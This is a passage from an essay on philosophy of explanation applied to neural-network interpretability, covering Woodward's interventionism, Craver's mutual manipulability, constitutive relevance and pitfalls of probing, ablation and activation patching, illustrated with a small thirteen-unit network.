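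A causal network leaves out what its variables consist of, even when it includes equations. In the small model of the matching-pairs task, $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches. $B_1$ could be a number in a computer's memory, the voltage on a wire, or a clerk's tick on a card.

The model also omits the steps by which one variable determines another. $C$ is 1 when $B_1$ equals $B_2$, and this rule fits both the comparing network, which subtracts, and the counting network, which adds. Nor does the model specify whether a variable corresponds to one part of the network or several. $B_1$ corresponds to two units in the first hidden layer, but the single unit that holds $p$ carries the same information in the comparing network's second hidden layer.

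A causal graph also contains no spatial or geometrical information, such as where the channels sit in a nerve cell's membrane (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023).

A researcher can fill some of these gaps by adding variables. Splitting $B_1$ into $h_1$ and $h_2$ shows that it has two parts, and inserting the second hidden layer before $C$ shows the subtraction. But the new variables and arrows leave out the same kinds of detail at a finer scale.

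### Woodward's argument

Woodward's two papers contain an argument that dependence is enough for explanation, although his own conclusion is more cautious. The argument starts from the claim that a factor explains an outcome only if it makes a difference to it. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A player chalks a cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. Some chalk passes from the cue to the cue ball and then to the eight ball. An unbroken physical process connects the chalk to the eight ball's fall, but the chalk makes no difference to whether the ball falls. A complete account of what touched what would include the chalk, and only comparing the shot with one without chalk shows that the chalk is irrelevant.

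People can also know that something makes a difference without knowing how. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves headaches many years before anyone understood its mechanism, so "aspirin relieves headaches" can't be a claim about the particular mechanism. The philosopher Jonathan Waskan, whose *Mechanistic explanation at the limit* Woodward is answering, suggests it means only that some mechanism connects the two. Woodward replies that some mechanism also connects the chalk to the pocketed ball.

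Woodward's main step is to treat knowledge of a mechanism as more detailed information about what would change what. Aspirin is an example. Injured tissue makes prostaglandins, which cause swelling and take part in pain signalling. Two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, help to make them from an acid that has to pass through a tunnel in each enzyme, and aspirin blocks the tunnels. One of the prostaglandins that COX-1 makes protects the stomach lining, which is why aspirin can upset the stomach. Someone who knows this mechanism can infer that removing the prostaglandins in some other way should also relieve pain, and that a drug that blocked only COX-2 might spare the stomach.

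Woodward can also explain why looking inside a system feels like progress. In one Rube Goldberg machine (a contraption that does something simple in a needlessly complicated way), turning the handle of a toy cash register starts a chain of events, involving a golf ball, a toy bus and a mousetrap, that eventually turns the page of a book. Cutting any string or tilting any platform breaks the connection between handle and page, but each single link, such as the one between the bus and the ball it hits, survives most of these changes. Woodward thinks explanations are deeper when they rely on relationships that hold in more circumstances, so on his view describing the individual links explains more than saying that the handle turns the page.

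If an explanation identifies what makes a difference to a behaviour, it can omit details that make none. Bacteria adapt to a steady level of an attractant, so that their movement stops depending on how much of it there is. In one model, this adaptation requires a precise amount of the enzyme CheR, while in another it occurs over a wide range of amounts. Experiments support the second model, so an explanation of the adaptation needn't give the exact amount of CheR. Woodward goes further with ecological networks, where certain patterns of connection may protect the network against random extinctions whichever species it contains.

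The argument succeeds against the view that mechanisms explain independently of what would happen if things were different, but it doesn't quite establish the causal-network view. Woodward writes that mechanistic explanation involves "difference-making information all the way down", but he adds that this information is organised in space and time, and he allows that a mechanism may involve more than finer-grained dependence. Spatial organisation matters in a cell, where a protein in the wrong place does nothing. Organisation in space and time probably matters less as an addition to the causal network of a neural network, because the distance between two units on a chip doesn't affect the output and the arrows already show the order of the calculation.

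### Causes without mechanisms in medicine

Epidemiologists disagree about whether to accept that one thing causes another before they have found the mechanism. Some demand the mechanism first, while others treat the body as a black box and infer causes from the pattern of who falls ill. The philosopher Alex Broadbent argues that demanding a mechanism is a bad method of causal inference. He still thinks, much as Waskan does, that a causal generalisation in epidemiology is a claim that some underlying mechanism exists.

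Researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer before they worked out the molecular mechanisms. According to Woodward, though, they already had a rough idea of the mechanism. They supposed that smoke leaves harmful substances in the lungs. If so, heavy smokers should get more cancer than light smokers, people who inhale deeply should get more than people who don't, and effective filters should reduce the risk. Researchers found patterns of this kind, and it would be a strange coincidence if some hidden factor produced all of them. The rough idea helped because it predicted further dependences that researchers could check.

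Broadbent's argument is about when to believe that something is a cause. It supports Woodward's point about aspirin, but an epidemiologist could accept Broadbent's argument and still think that "smoking causes lung cancer" does not explain how the disease arises.

### Describing a phenomenon again

Mechanists object that a summary of how outputs depend on inputs only describes the phenomenon. Siegel and Craver (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, refine this objection by distinguishing etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive explanations, which cite the underlying parts and activities. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, helps explain the pop because it shows what would have happened at a lower temperature. But the law only describes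 how gases expand when heated, so it gives no constitutive explanation of why they do.

They use the term "phenomenal model" for a description that covers a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modifies the outputs, but leaves out the causal structure inside. As a constitutive explanation, such a model is no better than saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". The list of all sixteen inputs to the thirteen-unit network, with their answers, is a phenomenal model. It explains why changing $x_1$ flipped an answer, but not why the network can judge whether two pairs are alike.

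Siegel and Craver accept Woodward's interventionist account of causal relevance, but they object that he and Michael Rescorla, another interventionist, overlook constitutive explanation. Rescorla's examples are Bayesian models of perception, which predict what people see from the light reaching the eye and from their prior expectations. Siegel and Craver agree that such a model can explain why John sees a green circle, but deny that it explains why his visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule.

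An interventionist can accept nearly all of this. In the 2013 paper, Woodward calls it shallow to explain a machine's behaviour by its input-output link alone, and he proposes adding the variables in between. Even a modest addition meets Siegel and Craver's standard. They accept a model of memory as a genuine constitutive explanation, though an incomplete one, if it captures how the real mechanism is organised but ignores the details of particular neurons. So the objection defeats causal networks with nothing between input and output, but it has much less force against the kind that interpretability researchers build, which consist largely of internal variables.

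### Networks and islands in human memory

The mechanists' objection may be appealing partly because of how people think about causes. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, review evidence that people want more than a statistical link. In one medical study, duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, while the usual freezing treatment did so in 60%. Johnson and Ahn suggest that people doubt this result until they hear that the tape irritates the skin and so provokes an immune response against the virus.

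A 1995 experiment by Ahn and colleagues tested this preference. One group of participants rated how strong a correlation a sentence like "John does not know how to drive" implied between John and traffic accidents. Another group, asked to attribute John's accident to a cause, blamed John more readily after reading that sentence than after reading that he is much more likely than other people to have accidents, a statistical statement that implied an equally strong correlation. This result is compatible with interventionism, because the sentence about driving, unlike the statistical one, suggests what would have prevented the accident, such as lessons.

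Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands*, asked whether people store causal knowledge as a single connected network or as separate mechanisms (islands), with no felt connection between events on different islands. They ran five experiments with chains in which A causes B and B causes C, and asked whether people would conclude that A causes C. Some chains stay within one familiar unit (exercising, becoming thirsty, drinking water), while others cross from one unit to another (having sex, becoming pregnant, feeling nauseous).

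Participants accepted that the first event causes the last in chains like the exercise one, but tended not to in chains like the pregnancy one, even though they considered both links in those chains strong. The first three experiments established this difference, and the last two showed that it was not explained by good reasons for rejecting such an inference. Johnson told the Yale Daily News that if people stored causes in a network, "all causal chains should be transitive".

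These results support islands, but they are about human reasoning and don't establish what explains a behaviour. By Woodward's definition, sex does cause nausea, since preventing sex would lower the chance of pregnancy and therefore of nausea. People who deny this are reporting which things are associated in their memory. Intuitions about mechanisms are unreliable in other ways too. According to *Causal reasoning without mechanism*, even experienced cyclists can't reliably draw what makes a bicycle work, and most people think they have more causal knowledge than they do.

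### An oracle for interventions

One way to avoid relying on these intuitions is to imagine an oracle that correctly answers every question about what would happen under an intervention but never mentions parts. Could someone with this oracle explain how a network works?

If the owner may ask the oracle only about the inputs and the final answer, the mechanists are right, because the oracle gives the same replies for the comparing network and the counting network. The owner can predict every answer but cannot tell which method produced it.

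Suppose the owner can also ask about internal variables, identified only by number. In the comparing network, 1 to 4 are the inputs, 5 to 8 the first hidden layer, 9 to 12 the second, and 13 the output. To find out what variable 9 depends on, the owner fixes all the others and changes them one at a time. Only 5, 6, 7 and 8 have any effect. Raising 5 or 6 raises variable 9 by the same amount, raising 7 or 8 lowers it by the same amount, and it never falls below zero. So variable 9 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_5 + v_6 - v_7 - v_8)$, where $v_5$ is the value of variable 5 and so on. The owner can find the rule for every other unit in the same way, and so learn all the wiring and what each part does without the oracle ever describing a part.

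A mechanist may rightly point out that the owner, not the oracle, produced this explanation, since the oracle's replies explain nothing until somebody finds the rules in them. But the owner needed no other kind of evidence to find those rules. The owner still doesn't know whether each numbered variable is one physical device or a thousand, or what the devices are made of. For a computer program that hardly matters, because the same program should give the same answers on different hardware.

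The owner would be much worse off with a large language model. The oracle could give billions of true replies, and the useful ones would concern variables like "the first pair matches", which have no number on its list. Interventionism does little to help find them. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that the theory, as it stands, places no effective limits on the choice of variables, so it either can't prefer a high-level explanation to a low-level one or favours explanations that are too high-level. This is close to her complaint about quarter-cells, and it means that a researcher can't avoid the problem of choosing parts by talking about variables instead.

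Siegel and Craver also worry that many true claims about interventions explain nothing. For example, damaging a brain region may impair memory only because a neighbouring area swells. The oracle's owner can dismiss this case, because an operation that affects memory by another route isn't an intervention on the region. A harder case is a region that, when stimulated, produces apparently complete memories only because activity spreads to its neighbours. Stimulating the region does cause the memories. The owner can learn whether ordinary remembering depends on the region by asking what happens when it is silent. But the owner still needs a rule for deciding which replies would make the region a working part of memory, and the oracle can't provide one because its replies don't mention parts.

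## Whether being a component is more than lying on a causal path

The rule the oracle's owner needs is about *constitutive relevance*, the relation between a working part and the behaviour it helps to produce. Much of the dispute between the component requirement and the causal-network view depends on what this relation is. If every mediator between input and output is a component, then patching experiments already find components, and people who draw causal networks already list them. If being a component requires something more, a list of mediators may include some that are not components, however good the experiments behind it.

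### Mutual manipulability

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver proposed a test for components based on neuroscientists' practice. In a top-down experiment on spatial memory, researchers put rats in familiar mazes and recorded brain activity in the hippocampus. In bottom-up experiments, they suppressed that activity and observed how well the rats found their way. According to *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, scientists typically infer they have found a component when the results of the two kinds of experiment match.

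Craver called his test *mutual manipulability*. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it as three conditions that are together sufficient for constitutive relevance:

1. The item is a part of the system.
2. In the circumstances at issue, some change to the item's activity changes the behaviour of the whole.
3. In those circumstances, some change to the behaviour of the whole changes the item's activity.

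Being a part isn't enough, because hubcaps are parts of a car but have nothing to do with how it runs. Condition 2 excludes sterile effects, Craver's name for side effects like Franklin-Hall's vibrating membrane. Condition 3 is meant to exclude background conditions, which are necessary for the behaviour but unaffected by it.

Craver also counts a part as irrelevant if conditions 2 and 3 both fail. If only one fails, the test is inconclusive.

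### Changing a whole

Condition 3 created a problem for the account. Craver required both changes to be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense, so an intervention on the rat's navigating could affect the hippocampus only through the navigating. But the activity of the hippocampus is supposed to be part of the navigating, and a change to a whole cannot happen first and then spread to its parts.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, press this objection. By Craver and colleagues' account of it, there are three ways to understand an intervention on the whole that also changes a part:

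- The intervention changes the whole, which then causes the part to change.
- The intervention changes the part, which then causes the whole to change.
- The intervention changes the part and the whole separately, as a common cause of both.

The first two require causation between a whole and its part, which both sides of this debate reject. Craver and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who insisted that a cause must be distinct from its effect. Saying a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaker to say its first half. The third breaks the rule that an intervention may reach the effect only through the cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that, within Woodward's theory, mutual manipulability implies either that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything or that constitution is a form of causation.

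Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, describes the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true as they stand: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test, and the claim that causation between levels makes no sense. Craver's test requires intervening on a whole to change its parts, and by Woodward's theory the whole would then cause changes in its parts. Romero thinks the conflict is only apparent, because the interventions that reveal components are "fat-handed", meaning they change the part and the whole together. That is a reasonable description of the experiments, but accepting it means giving up the claim that they use ideal interventions.

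*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists perform such manipulations all the time, so something must be wrong with the criticism. Scientists do perform these experiments, but it doesn't follow that Craver described them correctly. In 2021, he and his co-authors repaired the account by describing the experiments differently.

### Matched experiments

In the maze experiment, the researcher puts a rat in a maze to start the process and then records what happens during it, without intervening on "navigating" itself. Craver and colleagues therefore treat a behaviour as a process that runs from a starting condition to an end condition, and components as items that do something in between. Each intervention is then on an earlier stage of the process than the one measured, so nothing has to act on its own parts.

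Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when someone touches its head. The sensory neuron ALML is a candidate component. Three experiments test whether it is one, and each has a direct counterpart in the thirteen-unit network, where the candidate is $h_1$ and the behaviour is answering "no" when only the first pair differs.

| Experiment | In the worm | In the network |
|---|---|---|
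| Top-down | Touch the head and record ALML while the worm backs away | Give the input (1,0,0,0) and record $h_1 = 1$ while the network answers no |
| Bottom-up, inhibitory | Touch the head with ALML disabled and see whether the worm still backs away | Give (1,0,0,0) with $h_1$ set to 0; the answer becomes yes |
| Bottom-up, excitatory | Stimulate ALML directly and see whether the worm backs away | Give (0,0,0,0) with $h_1$ patched to 1; the answer becomes no |

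Changing the input and recording an activation is therefore the top-down experiment, while ablation and patching are the bottom-up ones. Craver and colleagues consider it a half-truth to call top-down experiments merely correlational, as scientists often do. They argue that the experimenter produces the starting condition and so learns that it causes the item's activity. Recording $h_1$ under different inputs likewise shows that the inputs affect $h_1$, while ablation and patching test whether $h_1$ affects the answer.

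A fourth requirement is *matching*. The activity that the researcher produces or suppresses in the bottom-up experiments must be of the same kind as the activity recorded in the top-down one, and its values must fall in an overlapping range. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, but the experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. Both the touch and the pulses "activate" the neuron, but they produce different activities. Differences in amount can also mislead. Touching the head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the cell, but no amount of touching with a hair will.

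The small network shows why the range matters. On the input (0,0,1,0), patching $h_1$ to 1 changes the answer from no to yes, but patching it to 200 leaves the answer at no, because $y$ is then $199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01$. A researcher who tried only 200 would conclude that $h_1$ has no influence on this answer. Patching in a value from a real run avoids this mistake for a single unit, because the unit takes that value in ordinary use.

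When an item passes all four requirements, Craver and colleagues conclude that it lies causally between the starting condition and the end condition, and they hold that constitutive relevance consists in this "causal betweenness". The experiments are only evidence of betweenness, and an item can lie between the two conditions without passing all four requirements. For example, either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one may change nothing measurable, even though both were regulating it.

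### No remainder

This answers the charge of incoherence, but Craver and colleagues drop the old condition 1, which required the item to be a part of the system. They argue that this requirement is trivial if "the system" is just the collection of items involved in the behaviour. They also write that constitutive relevance "amounts to a kind of causal mediation". A reader could fairly ask whether constitution is still a distinct relation.

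Şerban argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026, *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*) that the 2021 account escapes incoherence by replacing a hierarchy of parts and wholes with a sequence of causes in time, and so removes the content that "constitution" was supposed to have. Harinen anticipated something like this in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018), where he extended Woodward's theory to cover mechanisms and found that an important subset of the relations between levels are causal.

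Şerban supports the argument with classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical impulse that travels along a nerve cell. She argues that such experiments, when they meet the formal requirements of the 2021 account, establish causal mediation and need no constitutive interpretation. If a researcher stimulates the nerve cell from Franklin-Hall's example and records sodium flowing in, then blocks the sodium channels and finds that the impulse fails, she has learned that the stimulus produces the impulse by way of the sodium. Adding that the inflow "partly constitutes" the impulse would not change any prediction about the cell.

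The history of the same research gives defenders of constitution some support. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the large nerve fibre of the squid with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage across the cell's membrane at a chosen value. Voltage and current normally affect each other in feedback loops, and the clamp breaks these loops so that researchers can measure the current at each voltage. Goodman-Wilson (2011) recounts in *The Manipulated Mechanism* that Hodgkin and Huxley had good evidence of causal connections and a mathematical model that fitted their data, but refused to call the model an explanation because they worried that its terms might not refer to anything real in the cell.

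So two scientists who knew what depended on what still thought they were missing the parts. They lacked evidence that certain variables stood for real things. An interventionist wants that evidence too, since nobody can intervene on a variable that stands for nothing. Once researchers had found the channels, they could block and open them like any other mediator.

In *Manipulationist New Mechanism* (2025), Aizawa makes a different objection, pointing out that the 2021 account covers only experiments that cross levels and leaves out how scientists combine these with experiments on a single level. On his own theory, scientists often infer components as the best explanation of their results. He is probably right about how they discover parts, but Şerban's claim still stands, because a part inferred this way may be only a mediator.

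Şerban also considers three defences of constitution: that it comes in two types, that constitutive explanations have a value of their own, and that mechanisms have levels. She replies that none of them can make constitution distinctive once someone identifies it with causal betweenness. This reply is hard for Craver and colleagues to resist, because they made that identification themselves. They do add that a continuous productive process must link a cause to its effect, and that true claims about interventions are only evidence of such a process. This addition makes no practical difference in a neural network, because every effect of one unit on another runs through a series of arithmetic steps that anyone can inspect.

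Critics who want to keep constitution separate have to reject the identification, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) do in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. They agree with Şerban that the 2021 account turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, but they count this as a failure. Their alternative is the "No De-Coupling" theory. As *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* describes it, scientists find that they cannot intervene on a whole without changing its parts, and they posit constitution as the best explanation of this.

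The small network contains a relation of this sort. Nobody can change $B_1$, the three-variable model's record of whether the first pair matches, without changing $h_1$ or $h_2$ in the network. The value of $B_1$ just is a fact about the values of these units, so they don't cause $B_1$ or lie between it and anything else. "No remainder" therefore goes too far if it means that causal mediation is the only relation an explanation of a network needs, because the explanation must also include which units hold which quantity.

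This doesn't rescue constitutive relevance. The relation between $B_1$ and its two units connects a quantity with the things that hold it, while constitutive relevance was supposed to connect a part with the behaviour it helps to produce. Mediation seems to be enough for the second relation. Defenders of the causal-network view can therefore claim to have identified components whenever they have identified mediators in a suitable range of values. To meet the component requirement, they still have to describe what those components do.

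### A step that every behaviour depends on

Most modern language models contain normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size before the next layer uses them. Removing these steps is likely to disrupt nearly everything the model does. It isn't obvious whether this makes normalisation a component of, say, the model's ability to add two numbers, or only a condition that lets the real components work.

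A modified version of the small network makes the problem precise. Let the four inputs be the brightnesses of four dots. Dark dots have brightness 0, and all the lit dots in a picture have the same brightness, which varies between pictures. A new unit $s$ holds the largest of the four inputs (or 1 if every dot is dark), and the network divides each input by $s$ before computing $h_1$ to $h_4$. The answer now counts as "no" only if $y$ is above 0.005. A second output unit holds $x_1/s$, and the network reports that the first dot is lit if this value is above 0.5.

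On the dim picture (0.2,0,0,0), $s$ is 0.2, the rescaled inputs are (1,0,0,0), and $y$ is 0.01. The network correctly answers no and correctly reports that the first dot is lit. Both behaviours depend on $s$. Setting $s$ to 1 on this picture switches the rescaling off, so $y = 0.2 - 0.198 = 0.002$ and the answer becomes yes. The second output is then 0.2, so the network reports that the first dot is dark.

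The other two experiments both fail when run on the judgement about pairs at a fixed brightness. Changing the picture from (0.2,0.2,0,0), where both pairs match, to (0.2,0,0,0) changes the answer from yes to no but leaves $s$ at 0.2, so the top-down experiment detects no change in $s$. The excitatory experiment fails because no positive value of $s$ will turn a correct yes into a no. $s$ is neither relevant nor irrelevant by the 2007 test, because one condition holds and the other fails. Under the 2021 test, the researcher hasn't established that $s$ is a component and has no way to establish that it isn't.

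The results differ if the behaviour to be explained is keeping the answer steady when the picture dims. Dimming (1,0,0,0) to (0.2,0,0,0) changes $s$ from 1 to 0.2. Holding $s$ at 1 during this change lets $y$ fall to 0.002, and the answer flips. Patching $s = 0.2$ into the bright picture raises $y$ from 0.01 to 0.05, the same fivefold boost that the dim picture gets. In ordinary runs, $s$ takes both values. So $s$ is a component of the network's adjustment to brightness, but it looks like a background condition in the judgement about pairs at one brightness.

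Both conclusions came from causal evidence, but only after someone had chosen which pictures to compare. No experiment can determine that choice, because it depends on what the person asking wants explained.

Craver and colleagues would probably resist calling $s$ a background condition even at fixed brightness. They discuss a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Removing it makes pedalling useless, but the bracket doesn't change when someone pedals, and no one can drive the bicycle forward by adjusting it. It fails their test in the same way as $s$, yet they say it is clearly part of the drive train, because it takes part in an event between the pedalling and the motion.

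It is natural to count stable structures as components of a bicycle whenever the process needs them, but it isn't clear what would then exclude the power supply of the computer that runs the network. The power supply also fails the top-down and excitatory experiments and passes the inhibitory one. Baumgartner and Casini complain that the 2021 account includes nothing about what is *not* a component. That omission matters here because excluding background conditions was one of Craver's original aims.

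A stricter rule would count an item as a component of a behaviour only if it varies across the inputs that define the behaviour and carries some of the difference to the output. This rule excludes the power supply, and it excludes $s$ from the judgement about pairs at one brightness. It also excludes the bottom bracket, and every weight in a neural network, because weights stay fixed while the inputs change. Excluding the weights is less odd than it sounds, because they belong to the rules by which units act, so an explanation that describes what each component does will include them.

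The rule is less helpful in a real language model, where the scale of a layer's activations depends on all of them together. Almost any change to the input shifts the scale a little, so normalisation carries a small part of almost every effect. A researcher can measure how much by patching the other activations while holding the scale at its original value. If, hypothetically, normalisation carried one per cent of the effect for addition and sixty per cent for coping with unusually long inputs, the researcher would still have to decide how large a share makes it a component, because the experiments measure only the share.

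## What probes and interventions can show

A measured share of an effect is only as reliable as the experiment that produced it. Anyone can check an experiment on the thirteen-unit network against its wiring, but nobody can do this for a large trained network. In 2023, several groups of researchers showed that ablation, patching and editing can all mislead. Both views of explanation rely on these methods, so anyone using either view needs to know which claims a result supports.

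### Five claims about one property

A researcher who suspects that a network tracks some property of its input can make claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that a probe can read the property off the activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that changing it inside the network changes something later. She can go further and claim that the behaviour fails without the property (necessity) or that inserting the property produces the behaviour (sufficiency). The strongest claim is that the property plays a stated role, meaning that particular parts compute it from the input and particular later parts use it as the explanation describes.

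The thirteen-unit network shows that one of the first two claims can be true while the other is false. A probe on the first hidden layer can classify which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger with perfect accuracy, because $h_1 - h_2$ is 1 if $x_1$ is larger, −1 if $x_2$ is larger and 0 if they are equal. On the input (1,0,0,0), $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0. Swapping these values changes the probe's output to "$x_2$ is larger", but no later unit changes, because the second hidden layer receives only the sum $h_1 + h_2$. Setting both units to 0.5 erases the information about which number is larger, and the later units still don't change.

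| Claim | Experiment | "$x_1$ is larger than $x_2$" | "The first pair differs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Train a probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Yes | Yes |
| Used | Change only this property inside the network | No | Yes |
| Necessary | Remove only this property | No | Yes, for the "no" on (1,0,0,0) |
| Sufficient | Insert only this property | No | Yes, if the second pair matches |

The word "only" matters in the last three rows because setting both units to zero removes two properties at once, and the network uses just one of them. On (1,0,0,0), this ablation changes the answer to yes, and a researcher who had just seen the probe's perfect score might wrongly conclude that the network relies on which number is larger.

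Showing that the two units are necessary and sufficient doesn't establish their role either. They might signal *that* the first pair differs or measure *by how much* it differs. Both accounts give the same values on the sixteen inputs, which contain only 0s and 1s, but they give different values on (0.5,0,0,0). On that input $h_1$ is 0.5, so the units measure the size of the difference.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims in a similar way, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

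Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she may say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. She may not yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new trick for getting past the model's safeguards.

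Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure is rough because it depends on judging how strong a claim is from verbs such as "encodes", which writers use differently. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's young vocabulary and don't take it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

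Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the highest rung and consider most claims there very hard to verify. This seems too strict for neural networks. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one part ablated and nothing else altered, which no doctor can do with a patient. But Joshi and colleagues are right that she has to specify what she holds fixed during the second run, because an ablation can change what later parts of the network do.

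### Patterns in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some places passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, though the tests were uncorrected, as with the salmon. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance. It could do so because even a random network turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which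 activations go with positive reviews.

The remedy it proposes is a null test, in which the researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the supposed mechanism. She gives $B$ copies of the network random weights, runs the same method on each, and computes

$p = \dfrac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network}}{B + 1}$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't require many copies.

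Some probing results looked weaker when compared with those from 100 random copies of the model. Every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

The third test concerned a claim that language models hold a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe can estimate the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. The model's initial word vectors, before any further processing, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in these coordinates. After the researchers passed the vectors through layers with random weights, the figure was still about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that, so the model adds something to the map, but much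 less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

Sentiment may still be present in BERT, but these results show that a good probe score is weak evidence that the network *computes* it, because the words alone may account for the score. A null test can correct that inference, but it can't show that the network uses the information a probe can read. In the small network, for example, the designer chose the weights that produce $h_1 - h_2$, so the signal isn't an accident of random numbers, yet nothing in the network uses it.

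### Parts that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant. For example, a network might have an input $X$ of 0 or 1, a unit $A = X$, a backup unit $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(X - A)$, and the output $Y = A + B$. When $X$ is 1, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, so $Y$ is 1 and all of it comes from $A$. If a researcher sets $A$ to 0, $B$ rises to 1 and $Y$ doesn't change. $Y$ falls to 0 only if she also holds $B$ at 0, its normal value.

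McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something like this in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it prompts that require factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They measured each layer's direct effect by how much its own output added to the score of the model's preferred next word. They measured its total effect by how much that score changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They used 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

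For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, and outside the late layers the two measures hardly agreed. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it.

The later layers were compensating. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Attention layers move information between words. They alternate with MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary units like those in the thirteen-unit network. Some later MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The compensation was only partial, but it was still surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a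 technique that randomly switches off units and so might be expected to encourage backups.

This is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to test whether a part matters, but less so for the causal-network view itself, because an arrow from $A$ to $B$ describes the backup completely. A defender of the component requirement has to decide whether $B$ belongs to the mechanism. In ordinary runs $B$ stays at 0 and contributes nothing, which is a good reason to assign it to a different mechanism, the one that keeps the output steady after damage.

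By 2025, researchers were treating redundancy less as a curiosity and more as a normal property of large networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes it as overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. The pathways may all be active at once, or one may take over only when another fails. The recommended remedy in both cases is more targeted intervention.

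Suppose a network has two units, $A$ and $B$, that each copy the input $X$, and its output $Y$ is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuits containing only $A$, only $B$, and both units all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. But setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. The same experiment on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$, leaving only the circuit with both units.

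### Patching a single direction

Researchers often think that a network represents a property along a direction in its activations, which may involve many units at once. To test this, they patch only that direction. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations in the run that receives the patch, $\mathbf{a}'$ the list in the other run, and $\mathbf{v}$ a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

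$\mathbf{a} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{v}$

This replaces the amount of $\mathbf{v}$ in $\mathbf{a}$ with the amount in $\mathbf{a}'$ and leaves everything at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ alone.

Such a patch can mislead even in the thirteen-unit network. The inputs (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0) differ in which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger, and $h_1$ is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Patching $h_1$ alone from the second run into the first makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both 0 and changes the answer from no to yes. This wrongly suggests that the answer depends on which number is larger. Patching both units at once doesn't change the answer, because it only swaps their values.

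This happens because $h_1$ mixes two directions. The two inputs differ in $h_1 - h_2$, which nothing later in the network depends on. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ affects the answer, but it is 1 on both inputs. Patching $h_1$ alone turns the difference between the runs in $h_1 - h_2$ into a change in the sum.

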